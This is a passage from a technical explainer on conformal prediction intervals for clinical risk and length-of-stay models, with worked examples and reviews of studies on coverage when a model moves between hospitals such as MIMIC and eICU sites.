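- Conformal isotonic distributional regression estimates the whole distribution of stays for each prediction, on the condition that a higher prediction never makes a long stay less likely.
- Conformalized quantile regression works as described above, with smooth curves for the percentiles.

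All four methods had the correct average coverage at 90 percent and at every other level Allen and colleagues tried, but differences appeared when they sorted patients by predicted stay. The Least Squares Prediction Machine covered too many patients with short predicted stays and too few with long ones, and the two errors canceled out in the average. Conformal binning, the isotonic method and conformalized quantile regression had about the right coverage throughout the range, although theory does not guarantee this for conformalized quantile regression.

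Allen and colleagues also compared the methods with an interval score, which penalizes intervals for being wide and for missing the outcome. The three adaptive methods had almost identical scores, and the Least Squares Prediction Machine did clearly worse. The undercovered patients matter most to a hospital planning its beds, because a few very long stays can occupy as many bed-days as dozens of short ones.

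Adapting the interval's width helps only if some patients are harder to predict than others. Allen and colleagues also tested the first three methods on European temperature forecasts, where the size of the errors hardly depended on the forecast, and all three performed about equally well.

The Swiss test patients came after the calibration patients, so exchangeability was uncertain. The correct average coverage suggests that the relationship between predicted and actual stays had not changed much. But the results are averages over all 18 units, so they don't show whether coverage was correct in each unit.

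In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data*, Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard (2026) predicted length of stay for 61,538 admissions of all kinds to American hospitals, with a median stay of three days. Split conformal intervals of a single width covered 95.0 percent of stays, exactly the target. This was expected because they divided the patients at random, so the test patients resembled the calibration patients.

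When patients were sorted into fifths by the estimated uncertainty of their predictions, coverage was between 96.2 and 99.7 percent in the four least uncertain fifths and 81.7 percent in the most uncertain fifth. Every patient's interval was 16.3 days wide. For a typical patient, who goes home after three days, an interval that wide is correct but gives a ward manager little help with planning.

Dividing each error by the estimated uncertainty raised coverage in the hardest fifth to 90.9 percent and narrowed the intervals in the easiest fifth to 13.2 days. Average coverage was 94.3 percent. The gain in the hardest fifth is surprisingly large, since its intervals widened by only about one day.

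### Intervals that rely on the model

Quantile regression and Bayesian models can produce prediction intervals without a conformal step. If the model is right, these intervals have the correct coverage for every patient profile, which is a stronger property than the conformal guarantee. Otherwise, their coverage can take almost any value.

For example, suppose that a model's errors follow a normal distribution, but it estimates their standard deviation at two thirds of the true value. Its 90 percent intervals extend 1.64 estimated standard deviations to each side and cover only 73 percent of patients. With a conformal step that uses scaled errors, q would be about 2.47 instead of 1.64, because the held-out errors would be larger than the model's estimates imply, and coverage would return to 90 percent.

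Angelopoulos and Bates argue that Bayesian models rely on many assumptions that are false or that analysts can't verify. They recommend using such a model's output as a nonconformity score. The interval can then benefit from what the model gets right, while its average coverage doesn't depend on whether the model's assumptions are true.

Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues report that Bayesian intervals with a 95 percent target covered only 14.1 percent of stays. This is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general. The intervals were on average 0.75 days wide, while the model's typical error was about six days, so they were too narrow to include the ordinary variation between patients. They look more like ranges for the average stay of similar patients than for the stay of one patient.

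### What the guarantee leaves out

The chance that a particular patient's length of stay falls within a 90 percent interval can vary with the patient's profile, and may be 99 percent for some profiles and 60 percent for others. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful intervals with the stated coverage for every profile.

The guarantee also does not apply to a subgroup unless the hospital calibrates that group separately. In the American study, the miss rate among the hardest fifth of patients was nearly four times the 5 percent that the target allows.

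The third step of the proof can fail at another hospital. If stays there are longer or harder to predict, the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank, and coverage can fall below the target by an unknown amount.

Correct coverage does not make prediction intervals useful. A method could reach exactly 90 percent coverage without using the medical record, by giving a random 90 percent of patients an interval from zero days to infinity and the other 10 percent an empty interval.

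## Can an interval be placed around a patient's own risk?

A prediction set for death lists only the outcomes that remain plausible. A doctor who sees a predicted 20 percent risk of death may instead want a range for the risk itself, such as 15 to 27 percent.

A range for the risk and a prediction set for the outcome differ most when the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose every patient in a unit has a true risk of exactly 50 percent. The ideal range for the risk is then a single point. But Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Distribution-free binary classification* that any method with 90 percent coverage of the outcome must give both labels to at least 80 percent of these patients, however much data it has.

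Nobody observes a patient's true risk, and it is not clear what a patient's "own" risk is. A model estimates the share of patients with the same recorded values who die, so its prediction depends on what the hospital records. Suppose that half of all patients have high lactate, half are frail, and the two are unrelated. The risk of death is 5 percent with neither, 15 percent with one of them and 45 percent with both. For a patient who has high lactate but is not frail, a model that uses only lactate predicts 30 percent, and a model that uses only frailty predicts 10 percent. Both models are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUROC. A model that uses both variables predicts 15 percent, and adding another variable could change the prediction again.

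Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes from it that truly individual risks do not exist. An interval can only describe the risk of patients who share the same recorded values.

### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

A risk model fitted to a different sample of patients would give somewhat different predictions, and the bootstrap estimates how much they would vary. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the training patients, with replacement, and repeats the whole model-building process on it. After 1,000 repetitions, each new patient has 1,000 predicted risks, and the interval spans the middle 95 percent of them. A Bayesian model produces a similar interval from a probability distribution over its weights. For ordinary logistic regression,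 the analyst can instead calculate the ends of the interval as logit(risk) ± 1.96 × SE, where SE is the standard error of the logit, and convert them back to percentages.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of CRASH, an online tool for patients with head injuries. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59 percent risk of death or severide disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7 to 69.3 percent. They also fitted the same kind of model twice to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, first using 40,830 patients and then a random 500 of them, 35 of whom died. Predictions from the model fitted to 500 patients were far less stable. For one patient, it estimated a risk of 24 percent, with an interval from about 8 to 58 percent.

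Riley and colleagues recommend that developers quantify this uncertainty, partly because it exposes groups for whom a model has too little data. They cite a Bayesian model for patients starting chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for others. They don't recommend showing the interval to every patient. The patient groups they consulted generally wanted to see it. Other researchers object that a risk of 30 percent already expresses uncertainty, and that adding an interval may confuse or worry people.

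A bootstrap or Bayesian interval shows how much a patient's predicted risk would vary if the developers had built the model in the same way from other samples of the same population. It leaves out any error that all those samples would share. For example, if the model assumes that risk rises steadily with blood pressure, but very low pressure is the most dangerous, more data will narrow the interval around an incorrect prediction.

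### When good models disagree about a patient

Analysts can also build models in several ways and report the range of their predictions. Barreñada and colleagues did this for the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They varied the algorithm and its settings, the way variables were defined and missing values filled in, and the hospital that supplied the training patients (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They trained each of the 594 resulting versions on 100 random samples and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients from Leuven. The last column below shows how often a model disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was at least 10 percent, a common threshold for referral to a specialist surgeon.

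| What varied | Training patients | Average 95% range of one patient's risk | Models that disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 46 points | 12% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

The average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row. More training data almost eliminated the disagreement from sampling but hardly reduced the rest. A bootstrap interval from any one of the larger models would have been about a tenth as wide as the range across all of them.

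Not all of the 59,400 models were good. Even with 10,000 training patients, AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 and a few models were badly calibrated, so a careful developer would have rejected some of the models behind the range of predicted risks. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients. However, all the models used the same six predictors, and varying these would probably have widened the range of predicted risks.

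Such a range has no stated coverage. The models are not random draws from a population centered on the true risk, and they can all make the same mistake. The range is best read as a test of how much a prediction depends on choices another team might reasonably have made differently. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can still improve care on average even if an equally useful model would recommend a different treatment for the same patient.

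### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction, which Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, introduced, gives each patient two probabilities and comes with a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the model. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, describe a faster version that uses held-out patients, as split conformal prediction does:

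1. Apply the trained model to the held-out patients and to the new patient.
2. Add the new patient to the held-out group as if she had survived. Fit isotonic regression, which merges neighboring patients until the death rate never falls as the predicted risk rises. Her fitted value is p₀.
3. Repeat with the new patient counted as a death. Her fitted value is now p₁.

Here is an example with ten held-out patients, four of whom died, and a new patient with a predicted risk of 20 percent:

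| Predicted risk (%) | Outcome | Fit if she survives | Fit if she dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Survived | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Survived | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | Survived | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | Died | 25% | 33% |
| 12 | Survived | 25% | 33% |
| 18 | Survived | 25% | 33% |
| **20 (new)** | **Unknown** | **25%** | **67%** |
| 25 | Died | 50% | 67% |
| 35 | Survived | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | Died | 100% | 100% |
| 70 | Died | 100% | 100% |

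If she survives, she joins a block of four patients with one death, so p₀ is 25 percent. If she dies, she joins a block of three with two deaths, so p₁ is 67 percent. The gap is wide because adding one patient to only ten can change the estimates a lot. For a doctor who needs a single figure, *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives the formula m + (p₁ − p₀)(½ − m), where m is the midpoint of the pair, which comes to 48 percent here. Merging the pair loses the guarantee, but Vovk and colleagues found that merged probabilities from a cross-validated version were consistently more accurate than those from Platt scaling or plain isotonic regression.

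The probability that matches the patient's actual outcome is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. Suppose she survives, and someone knows all eleven patients and their outcomes but not which patient is the new one. By exchangeability, she is equally likely to be any of the eleven. If her fitted value is 25 percent, she must be one of the four patients in that block, one of whom died. Given what that person knows and the fitted value, the new patient's chance of death is therefore exactly 25 percent. The same argument works for every block.

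But the doctor can't know which probability is the calibrated one until the outcome is known. The pair is not a confidence interval either. In the simplest case, the method ignores the model and puts everyone in one block. If k of n held-out patients died, the pair is then k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1). For 120 deaths among 1,000 patients, that is 12.0 and 12.1 percent. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for the death rate would run from about 10 to 14 percent, which is 40 times as wide. Gupta and colleagues make the general point that the gap between the two probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the error in an estimated rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

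As Angelopoulos and colleagues note, the pair also describes patients with the same score, whose full profiles may differ. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2025) extends the method to specified subgroups and other kinds of prediction. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) extends it to quantities with no upper limit, which requires a conformal step.

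### Why an interval without assumptions stays wide

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that the conformal guarantee has no useful counterpart for individual risks when patient profiles never repeat. Profiles hardly ever repeat in intensive care, since each may contain dozens of laboratory values.

The proof compares two populations. In the first, every patient has a true risk of 20 percent. The second consists only of the patients in a very large registry drawn from the first, and each of them is given a hidden risk, chosen at random so that the average is 20 percent. No two patients in the registry share a profile, so the true risk for each profile is that patient's hidden risk.

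A researcher who samples a few thousand patients from the registry will almost never draw the same one twice, so the data will look just like data from the first world, and the method must produce the same intervals in both. To guarantee 90 percent coverage in every possible world, the method needs intervals wide enough to cover the secret risks in the second. Its intervals must therefore be just as wide in the first, where the true risk is 20 percent.

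Each patient's hidden risk could be either 0 or 100 percent, or the risks could be spread out in between, and the intervals have to allow for all these possibilities. Barber calculated that if every true risk is 20 percent, intervals with 90 percent coverage must average at least 75 percentage points in length, even with unlimited data. If every true risk is 5 percent, the minimum average is 25 points.

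A narrow interval therefore has to rest on an assumption, such as that similar patients have similar risks or that a logistic regression has the right form. The theorem shows that the coverage of bootstrap intervals depends on such an assumption, which no amount of data can replace. These assumptions are often reasonable, and the theorem doesn't show that bootstrap intervals are wrong.

### Rates for groups of patients

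Gupta and colleagues asked what can be guaranteed instead. They first showed that replacing the full profile with the model's score is not enough if the score almost never takes the same value twice. If a recalibration method could guarantee predictions within ε of the true death rate at each score, the prediction plus or minus ε would be an assumption-free interval for that rate. By the two-worlds argument, such intervals can't become short. Platt scaling gives different scores different probabilities, so it can't have this guarantee, though it may still work well in practice.

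The promise becomes possible if the analyst sorts patients into a limited number of bins by predicted risk and gives everyone in a bin its observed death rate. Each bin then contains many patients, and their average outcome settles near the bin's true rate however much the risks inside it vary. With B bins, N held-out patients in a given bin and an observed rate r there, Gupta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − α

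|true rate − r| ≤ √(2 r(1 − r) ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N

for all the bins at once. With ten bins, α = 0.1 and an observed rate of 20 percent, the margin is 9.5 percentage points for a bin of 500 patients and 2.3 points for a bin of 5,000.

The doctor can then say that 18 to 22 percent of patients with similar predictions die. But these patients may still include groups with very different risks, such as heart surgery and medical patients.

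### Why the new hospital is missing from the interval

All these methods measure variation among patients from the source hospital. The bootstrap resamples them, a Bayesian model learns its weights from them, and the guarantees for Venn-Abers prediction and binning assume that the new patient comes from the same population. With enough source patients the intervals become very narrow, but they still don't account for the difference between hospitals. The network that Uddin and colleagues recalibrated in Boston still had a slope of 0.72 in eICU, so a narrow interval set in Boston would have been placed around miscalibrated predictions there.

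An analyst can include the hospital by modeling it. The simplest way is to assume that each hospital shifts all its patients' risks up or down on the logit scale, with a standard deviation of τ between hospitals. The ends of the interval are then roughly

logit(risk) ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²).

For a predicted risk of 20 percent, a standard error of 0.19 gives an interval of 15 to 27 percent. If τ is 0.25, about what the 2018 results from Johnson and colleagues imply, the interval widens to 12 to 32 percent. Even with unlimited source patients, the interval would still be 13 to 29 percent. Nobody can estimate τ from MIMIC alone, because MIMIC covers a single hospital. The formula also leaves out differences that affect some patients more than others.

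The other way is to use patients from the new hospital. Riley and colleagues suggest plotting observed against predicted risk in a local sample and reading the range from the confidence interval around the curve. In their example, a model for the return of breast cancer within five years, patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent had an actual risk of about 25 to 45 percent. The range excluded the prediction, a discrepancy that a bootstrap interval from the original data could not have revealed. Like the rate for a bin, this range applies to everyone with the same prediction. Separate curves for heart surgery and medical patients would be more specific, but each would use fewer patients and have a wider interval.

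## What happens to coverage when the interval was set at another hospital?

A hospital that adopts a model and its conformal intervals from elsewhere also adopts the threshold q, which depends on how large the model's errors were at the source. If the model's errors are larger at the new hospital, the intervals are too narrow and fewer of them contain the true outcome.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

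An interval contains the true outcome exactly when that outcome's nonconformity score is at most q. For a given q, the loss of coverage is therefore

loss = P(score ≤ q at the source) − P(score ≤ q at the target).

This loss of coverage can't be larger than the total variation distance between the scores at the two hospitals. If you draw a histogram of the scores at each hospital, each with a total area of 1, and lay one over the other, the distance is the share of one histogram that lies outside the other. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't overlap. The bound holds because the distance is also the largest difference between the hospitals in the probability of any set of scores, and "all scores up to q" is one such set. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof that also allows for the random draw of the conformal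 calibration set.

Suppose that a model's errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero at both hospitals, but are 1.5 times as spread out at the target. A 90 percent interval from the source extends 1.645 source standard deviations to each side. That is 1.10 standard deviations at the target, which covers 73 percent of patients. The loss is 17 percentage points, compared with a maximum of 19 given the total variation distance. Coverage falls by a similar amount, to 74 percent, if the spread stays the same but every prediction is one standard deviation too low.

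Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound, in which the held-out patients need not be independent or come from a single population. Let R be the list of all n + 1 scores, and let Rⁱ be the same list after the new patient and held-out patient i trade places. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) × Σ d(R, Rⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance and the sum runs over the held-out patients. If the patients are exchangeable, trading places changes nothing, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns. The generality has a price. With independent patients from two hospitals, each trade changes two entries in the list, so the bound can be almost twice as large as the simpler one. In the example above it would allow a loss of about 25 points instead of 19.

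Barber and colleagues stress that the relevant distance is between the scores, and that it can be much smaller than the distance between the patients' full records. For example, if two laboratories report different numbers of decimal places, a computer could identify which hospital almost any record came from. The distance between the records would then be close to 1, and a bound based on it would allow a complete loss of coverage, even though the model's errors might be nearly the same at both hospitals.

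Even the total variation distance between the two hospitals' score distributions can overstate the loss of coverage, because coverage depends only on the share of scores below the threshold q. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, therefore use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose the target hospital's software rounds predicted risks to whole percentages and the source hospital's does not. Scores from the two hospitals then almost never match exactly, so the total variation distance is about 1, but the share of scores below q may hardly change.

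A hospital can't calculate any of these distances from its patients' records alone, because the scores depend on the true outcomes. If it knows the outcomes, it can simply count how many intervals contain them. The bounds explain how coverage fails but rarely help predict it, and Paul and Kuchibhotla call their practical value in conformal prediction debatable.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Correia and Louizos partly solved the problem of missing outcomes. A patient with a predicted risk of 10 percent has a score of 0.1 if she survives and 0.9 if she dies. Taking the lower score for every patient, and then the higher one, gives two distributions that enclose the real one. These two distributions set limits on the coverage loss averaged over all possible coverage targets, but the limits can be loose.

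### Intervals that become too wide

Coverage can also rise. If errors at the target hospital are only two thirds as spread out as at the source, a 90 percent interval covers almost 99 percent of patients. No patient is covered less well, but the intervals are 1.5 times as wide as they need to be.

A change in the mix of patients can raise or lower coverage, even if the model's errors within each group stay the same. Suppose intervals of a single width cover nearly all surgical patients and 80 percent of medical patients. If the source hospital has equal numbers of each, average coverage there is about 90 percent. It is about 84 percent at a hospital where four in five patients are medical, and about 96 percent where only one in five is. A conformal threshold can therefore give the wrong coverage under covariate shift even when the risk model is correct and so stays calibrated.

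Barber and colleagues proved that the limit on excess coverage is nearly the same as the limit on lost coverage, but without further assumptions nobody can know in advance which will occur. They illustrate the problem with records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Intervals with a 90 percent target covered 85.2 percent of the transfers in their original order, and did worst in a period when the transfers were noisier. After random shuffling, which makes the records exchangeable, coverage was 89.9 percent. The shift over time must explain the loss, since the records and the method were the same.

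### Sepsis patients from Boston to eICU

In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) evaluated prediction sets for death in the hospital. They trained a gradient boosting model on data from the first 24 hours in intensive care for 13,397 MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis. They used another 3,349 patients to set separate thresholds for survivors and for patients who died, then tested the sets on 4,187 further MIMIC-IV patients and 10,362 eICU patients.

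At the 90 percent level, the share of prediction sets that missed the outcome rose from 10.5 percent in MIMIC-IV to 11.8 percent in eICU, and the share containing both labels rose from 29.4 to 38.6 percent. The AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.800, so the model was worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived in the eICU data. Most of the added uncertainty appeared as two-label sets rather than errors.

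That was partly luck, because the sets depend only on the predicted risk, and in eICU more predictions happened to fall in the middle range that gets both labels. A patient unlike anyone in the Boston data still gets a single label if the model's prediction is extreme enough. The method can therefore miss patients who differ from those in the training data, although Yang and colleagues suggest that it flags them.

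One-label answers were wrong more than 10 percent of the time: 438 of 2,958 (15 percent) in MIMIC-IV and 1,221 of 6,358 (19 percent) in eICU. The MIMIC-IV figure doesn't break the guarantee, which averages over all patients, including those with two labels, whose sets can't be wrong. There were no empty sets, so all the errors fell on the 71 percent of patients with one label, and the overall error rate of 10.5 percent divided by 0.71 is about 15 percent. At the 95 percent level, coverage was nearly the same in both databases (95.0 and 94.8 percent), but the error rate among one-label answers rose from 10 to 14 percent.

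The two labels also differed greatly in reliability. Among patients labeled only "survives", 3.5 percent died in MIMIC-IV and 5.0 percent in eICU. Among those labeled only "dies", 48 percent survived in MIMIC-IV and 54 percent in eICU. Survivors outnumbered deaths by about five to one, so mislabeling a tenth of the survivors as "dies" produces nearly as many false "dies" labels as correct ones. A "dies" label still identifies patients at high risk, since overall mortality was about 17 percent, but a doctor should not read it as a 90 percent chance of death.

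Yang and colleagues compare their results with those of the same model without conformal prediction, which had error rates of 34.6 percent in MIMIC-IV and 43.8 percent in eICU. This comparison overstates the benefit of conformal prediction because they set the plain model's cutoff so that it missed no more deaths than the conformal version did, which caused many false alarms. Predicting survival for everyone would have been wrong for only about 17 percent of patients in either database.

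Yang and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria to identify sepsis in MIMIC-IV but the recorded admission diagnosis in eICU, so the two groups may differ in who counts as septic. About half of the survivors in MIMIC-IV received vasopressors, compared with 28 percent in eICU. But mortality was almost the same (16.5 and 17.0 percent), so the study gives little evidence about hospitals with very different death rates. It also pools all the eICU hospitals, so transferring a model between individual hospitals, as in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, is a stricter test.

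### The loss depends on the coverage target

A second study of the same databases shows that coverage can fall slightly at the 90 percent level but much more at other levels. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied septic patients on vasopressors a day after sepsis was identified. Its model predicted whether each patient would die, recover without vasopressors, or continue to need them over the next 48 hours. The table gives the results beside those of the mortality model. Empty prediction sets count as misses.

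| Outcome | Target | Coverage, MIMIC-IV | Coverage, eICU | Several labels, MIMIC-IV | Several labels, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 95% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 49.5% | 62.7% |
| Death in hospital | 90% | 89.5% | 88.2% | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| Death in hospital | 85% | 85.4% | 82.9% | 17.1% | 23.1% |
| Course of illness | 90% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 51.2% | 74.3% |
| Course of illness | 85% | 86.1% | 82.1% | 33.6% | 53.5% |
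| Course of illness | 80% | 81.2% | 72.9% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
| Course of illness | 75% | 76.7% | 65.0% | 7.1% | 15.9% |

For the course of illness, the difference in coverage between the databases grows from about 1 point at the 90 percent target to 12 points at 75 percent. At a high target, many patients get two or three labels, so the labels can include the outcome even when the model's top prediction is wrong. At a lower target, most patients get one label, so the model's poorer performance in eICU directly reduces coverage. In terms of the theory, the two cumulative distributions of scores are close together near the high thresholds and far apart near the lower ones. A hospital that lowers the target to get fewer ambiguous answers can't assume that coverage will hold as well as it did at 90 percent.

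The overall coverage of 89.7 percent in eICU also combines two errors in opposite directions. Each outcome had its own threshold, so coverage should have been about 90 percent for each. Instead, the sets covered 97.1 percent of the patients who died within 48 hours but only 86.4 percent of those who recovered.

### When coverage collapses

Eniolade (2026) reports a far more extreme result in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. He trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in India, 62.5 percent of whom had the disease. He set the conformal thresholds on 60 of these patients, with a coverage target of 90 percent, and tested the prediction sets on another 61. He then applied them to 97 patients from the free demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, of whom 23.7 percent had the disease.

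| Model | AUROC, India | AUROC, MIMIC-IV demo | Coverage, India | Coverage, MIMIC-IV demo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.49 | 80.3% | 23.7% |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.51 | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 | 0.58 | 96.7% | 22.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.48 | 91.8% | 21.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 1.00 | 0.48 | 98.4% | 24.7% |

Logistic regression gave every MIMIC-IV patient exactly one label. Its coverage equaled the share of patients with kidney disease, 23 of 97, as it would if the model had predicted kidney disease for everyone. Gradient boosting failed by giving about half of the patients empty sets. Its predictions had been almost perfect in India, so its threshold was probably so strict that only near-certain predictions got a label. The sepsis mortality model was better protected against losing coverage because its errors in Boston were larger,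 and its thresholds gave many patients both labels.

Eniolade calls the experiment a stress test, so these figures don't estimate what usually happens between hospitals. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the MIMIC-IV data, and he filled them with typical values from India. The failure may also have a simpler cause than differences between patients, such as a mismatch in the units or definitions of some inputs, though he did not test for one. He defined kidney disease in MIMIC-IV by a formula based on creatinine, which was also one of the models' inputs. A model that had learned anything useful about creatinine should therefore have ranked these patients well, but the AUROCs were close to chance.

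Eniolade attributes the 80.3 percent coverage of logistic regression in India to the model's poor calibration of risks, but the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on calibration. With only 60 patients to set the threshold and 61 to test it, a shortfall of this size in one of five models could easily be chance.

Resetting the threshold with outcomes from the target is one way to separate distribution shift from other problems. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, did this for models that use gene activity in the blood to predict death from sepsis. They had 936 patients in four cohorts and tested the models on each cohort after training on the other three. Coverage varied substantially between cohorts when the threshold came from other cohorts, but was close to the intended 90 percent when it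 came from the target cohort. This suggests that using thresholds from other cohorts was the main problem. However, the two smallest cohorts had 51 and 35 patients, so some of the variation between cohorts must be chance.

### Coverage that nobody reported

Some studies test a model's predictions at other hospitals but check its intervals only at the original hospital. Azam and Singh (2025), in *Clinical-Grade Blood Pressure Prediction in ICU Settings*, predicted blood pressure for 889 MIMIC-III patients and used quantile regression to give each prediction an 80 percent interval. The intervals covered 80.3 percent of systolic and 79.9 percent of diastolic pressures. The method had no conformal step, so this coverage was observed but not guaranteed, even at the Boston hospital where the MIMIC-III data were collected.

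In 378 eICU patients, the typical error was 30 percent larger, rising from 6.0 to 7.8 mmHg for systolic pressure and from 7.1 to 9.3 mmHg for diastolic pressure. Azam and Singh don't report how many of these patients' pressures fell within the intervals. If the errors were normally distributed and 1.3 times as spread out, and the intervals stayed the same width, coverage would fall from 80 to about 68 percent. If the whole increase came from a constant error instead, coverage would be about 66 percent. Actual coverage could be higher if the model gave the eICU patients wider intervals.

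The missing figure matters because Azam and Singh propose using the interval's width to guide care. Patients with an interval narrower than 15 mmHg would get standard monitoring, and those with one wider than 30 mmHg would get a manual check. A narrow interval justifies less checking only if it contains the true pressure as often as it should. Azam and Singh must have had the actual pressures to calculate the errors in eICU, so they could also have counted how many fell inside the intervals.

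## Can reweighting restore coverage without outcomes from the new hospital?

A hospital that adopts a model has its patients' records from the start, but collecting their outcomes takes time and work. Weighted conformal prediction needs only the records from the new hospital. It still uses held-out patients from the source hospital but gives more weight to those who resemble the new hospital's patients, so the threshold reflects the errors to expect with the new hospital's mix of patients.

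### Weighting the held-out errors

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced the method. Each held-out patient's weight is the density ratio w(xᵢ), which is how much more common that patient's profile is at the target hospital than at the source. The new patient has a weight w(x) too, but since her error is still unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The threshold q is the smallest value for which

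total weight of held-out errors up to q ≥ (1 − α) × (Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)).

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

In the earlier example, 19 length-of-stay errors gave a threshold of 6.2 days. Suppose nine of those errors, including the five largest, come from medical patients and the other ten from surgical patients. Medical patients make up half of the source hospital's patients and four-fifths of the target's, and the rest are surgical. The density ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for medical patients and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for surgical patients. For a new medical patient, the total weight is 9 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.4 + 1.6 = 20, so the errors up to q must have a combined weight of at least 18.

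| Possible threshold q | Weight of errors up to q, unweighted | Weight of errors up to q, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 days | 17 | 15.2 |
| 6.2 days | 18 | 16.8 |
| 13.5 days | 19 | 18.4 |
| Infinity | 20 | 20 |

The threshold rises from 6.2 to 13.5 days because the target has more patients whose stays are hard to predict. Angelopoulos and colleagues also illustrate the method with two groups.

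The proof resembles the one for ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose someone knows all 20 patients and their errors but not which patient is the new one. Each is equally likely to be the new one if there is no shift. Under a shift, a patient whose profile is four times as common at the target as at the source is four times as likely to be the new one as a patient whose profile is equally common at both. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the weights, and the new patient's error is at most q with a probability of at least 90 percent. Treating her error as infinite can only make the interval wider.

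### When the interval becomes infinite

If the new patient's own weight is more than 10 percent of the total, the held-out errors carry less than the required 90 percent of the weight, and her interval includes every possible length of stay. In the example, this happens when her density ratio is above 18.4/9, or about 2.04. If the target also admitted a few burn patients, six times as common there as at the source, they would all get infinite intervals. More held-out patients would help, but only if enough of them had profiles that are common at the target.

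The effective sample size measures how much information the weighting leaves:

effective sample size = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

The effective sample size equals the number of held-out patients if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if a single patient has almost all the weight. In the example, it is about 14 of the original 19. A small effective sample size also makes coverage less predictable. If 1,000 held-out patients have an effective sample size of 100, coverage will vary between calibration sets about as much as it would with 100 unweighted patients.

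The guarantee requires pure covariate shift. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient at the target also occurs at the source. Even then, it is exact only if the analyst knows the true density ratio.

### Estimating the density ratio

In practice, analysts have to estimate the density ratio, often by training a classifier to tell which hospital a record came from. If the classifier gives a record a probability p of coming from the target hospital, the estimated ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p). The constant of proportionality cancels out of the rule for q. With equal numbers of records from both hospitals, a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4, and 0.99 gives a weight of 99.

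A probability of 1 would give an infinite weight. This happened in about 2 percent of cases when Tibshirani and colleagues used a random forest as the classifier, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This prevents numerical problems but doesn't make up for the lack of comparable source patients.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, each with five inputs, and resampled the test data to create a covariate shift. Unweighted intervals with a 90 percent target covered 82.2 percent of the shifted measurements. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8 percent with the true density ratios and 91.0 percent with estimated ones. This was an easy case because it had few inputs, good overlap and a purely covariate shift. Even so, weights estimated with a random forest sometimes produced much longer intervals than weights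 from logistic regression, which had the right form for this artificial shift.

### A test on pairs of eICU hospitals

In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, Tuwani and Beam (2023) applied weighted conformal prediction to pairs of hospitals in eICU. They computed 306 features for each patient from 20 clinical variables. They used data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death, the first 24 hours to predict remaining length of stay, and the whole ICU stay to predict which of eight conditions (phenotypes) a patient had.

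For each pair, the source hospital's patients were split at random 100 times, with 70 percent used for training and 30 percent for setting the threshold. The weights came from a classifier trained on records from both hospitals. The table shows how often coverage at the target hospital fell below 90 percent and the average size of the sets or intervals.

| Task | Hospitals | Below 90%, unweighted | Below 90%, weighted | Average size, unweighted | Average size, weighted |
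|---|---|---|---|---|---|
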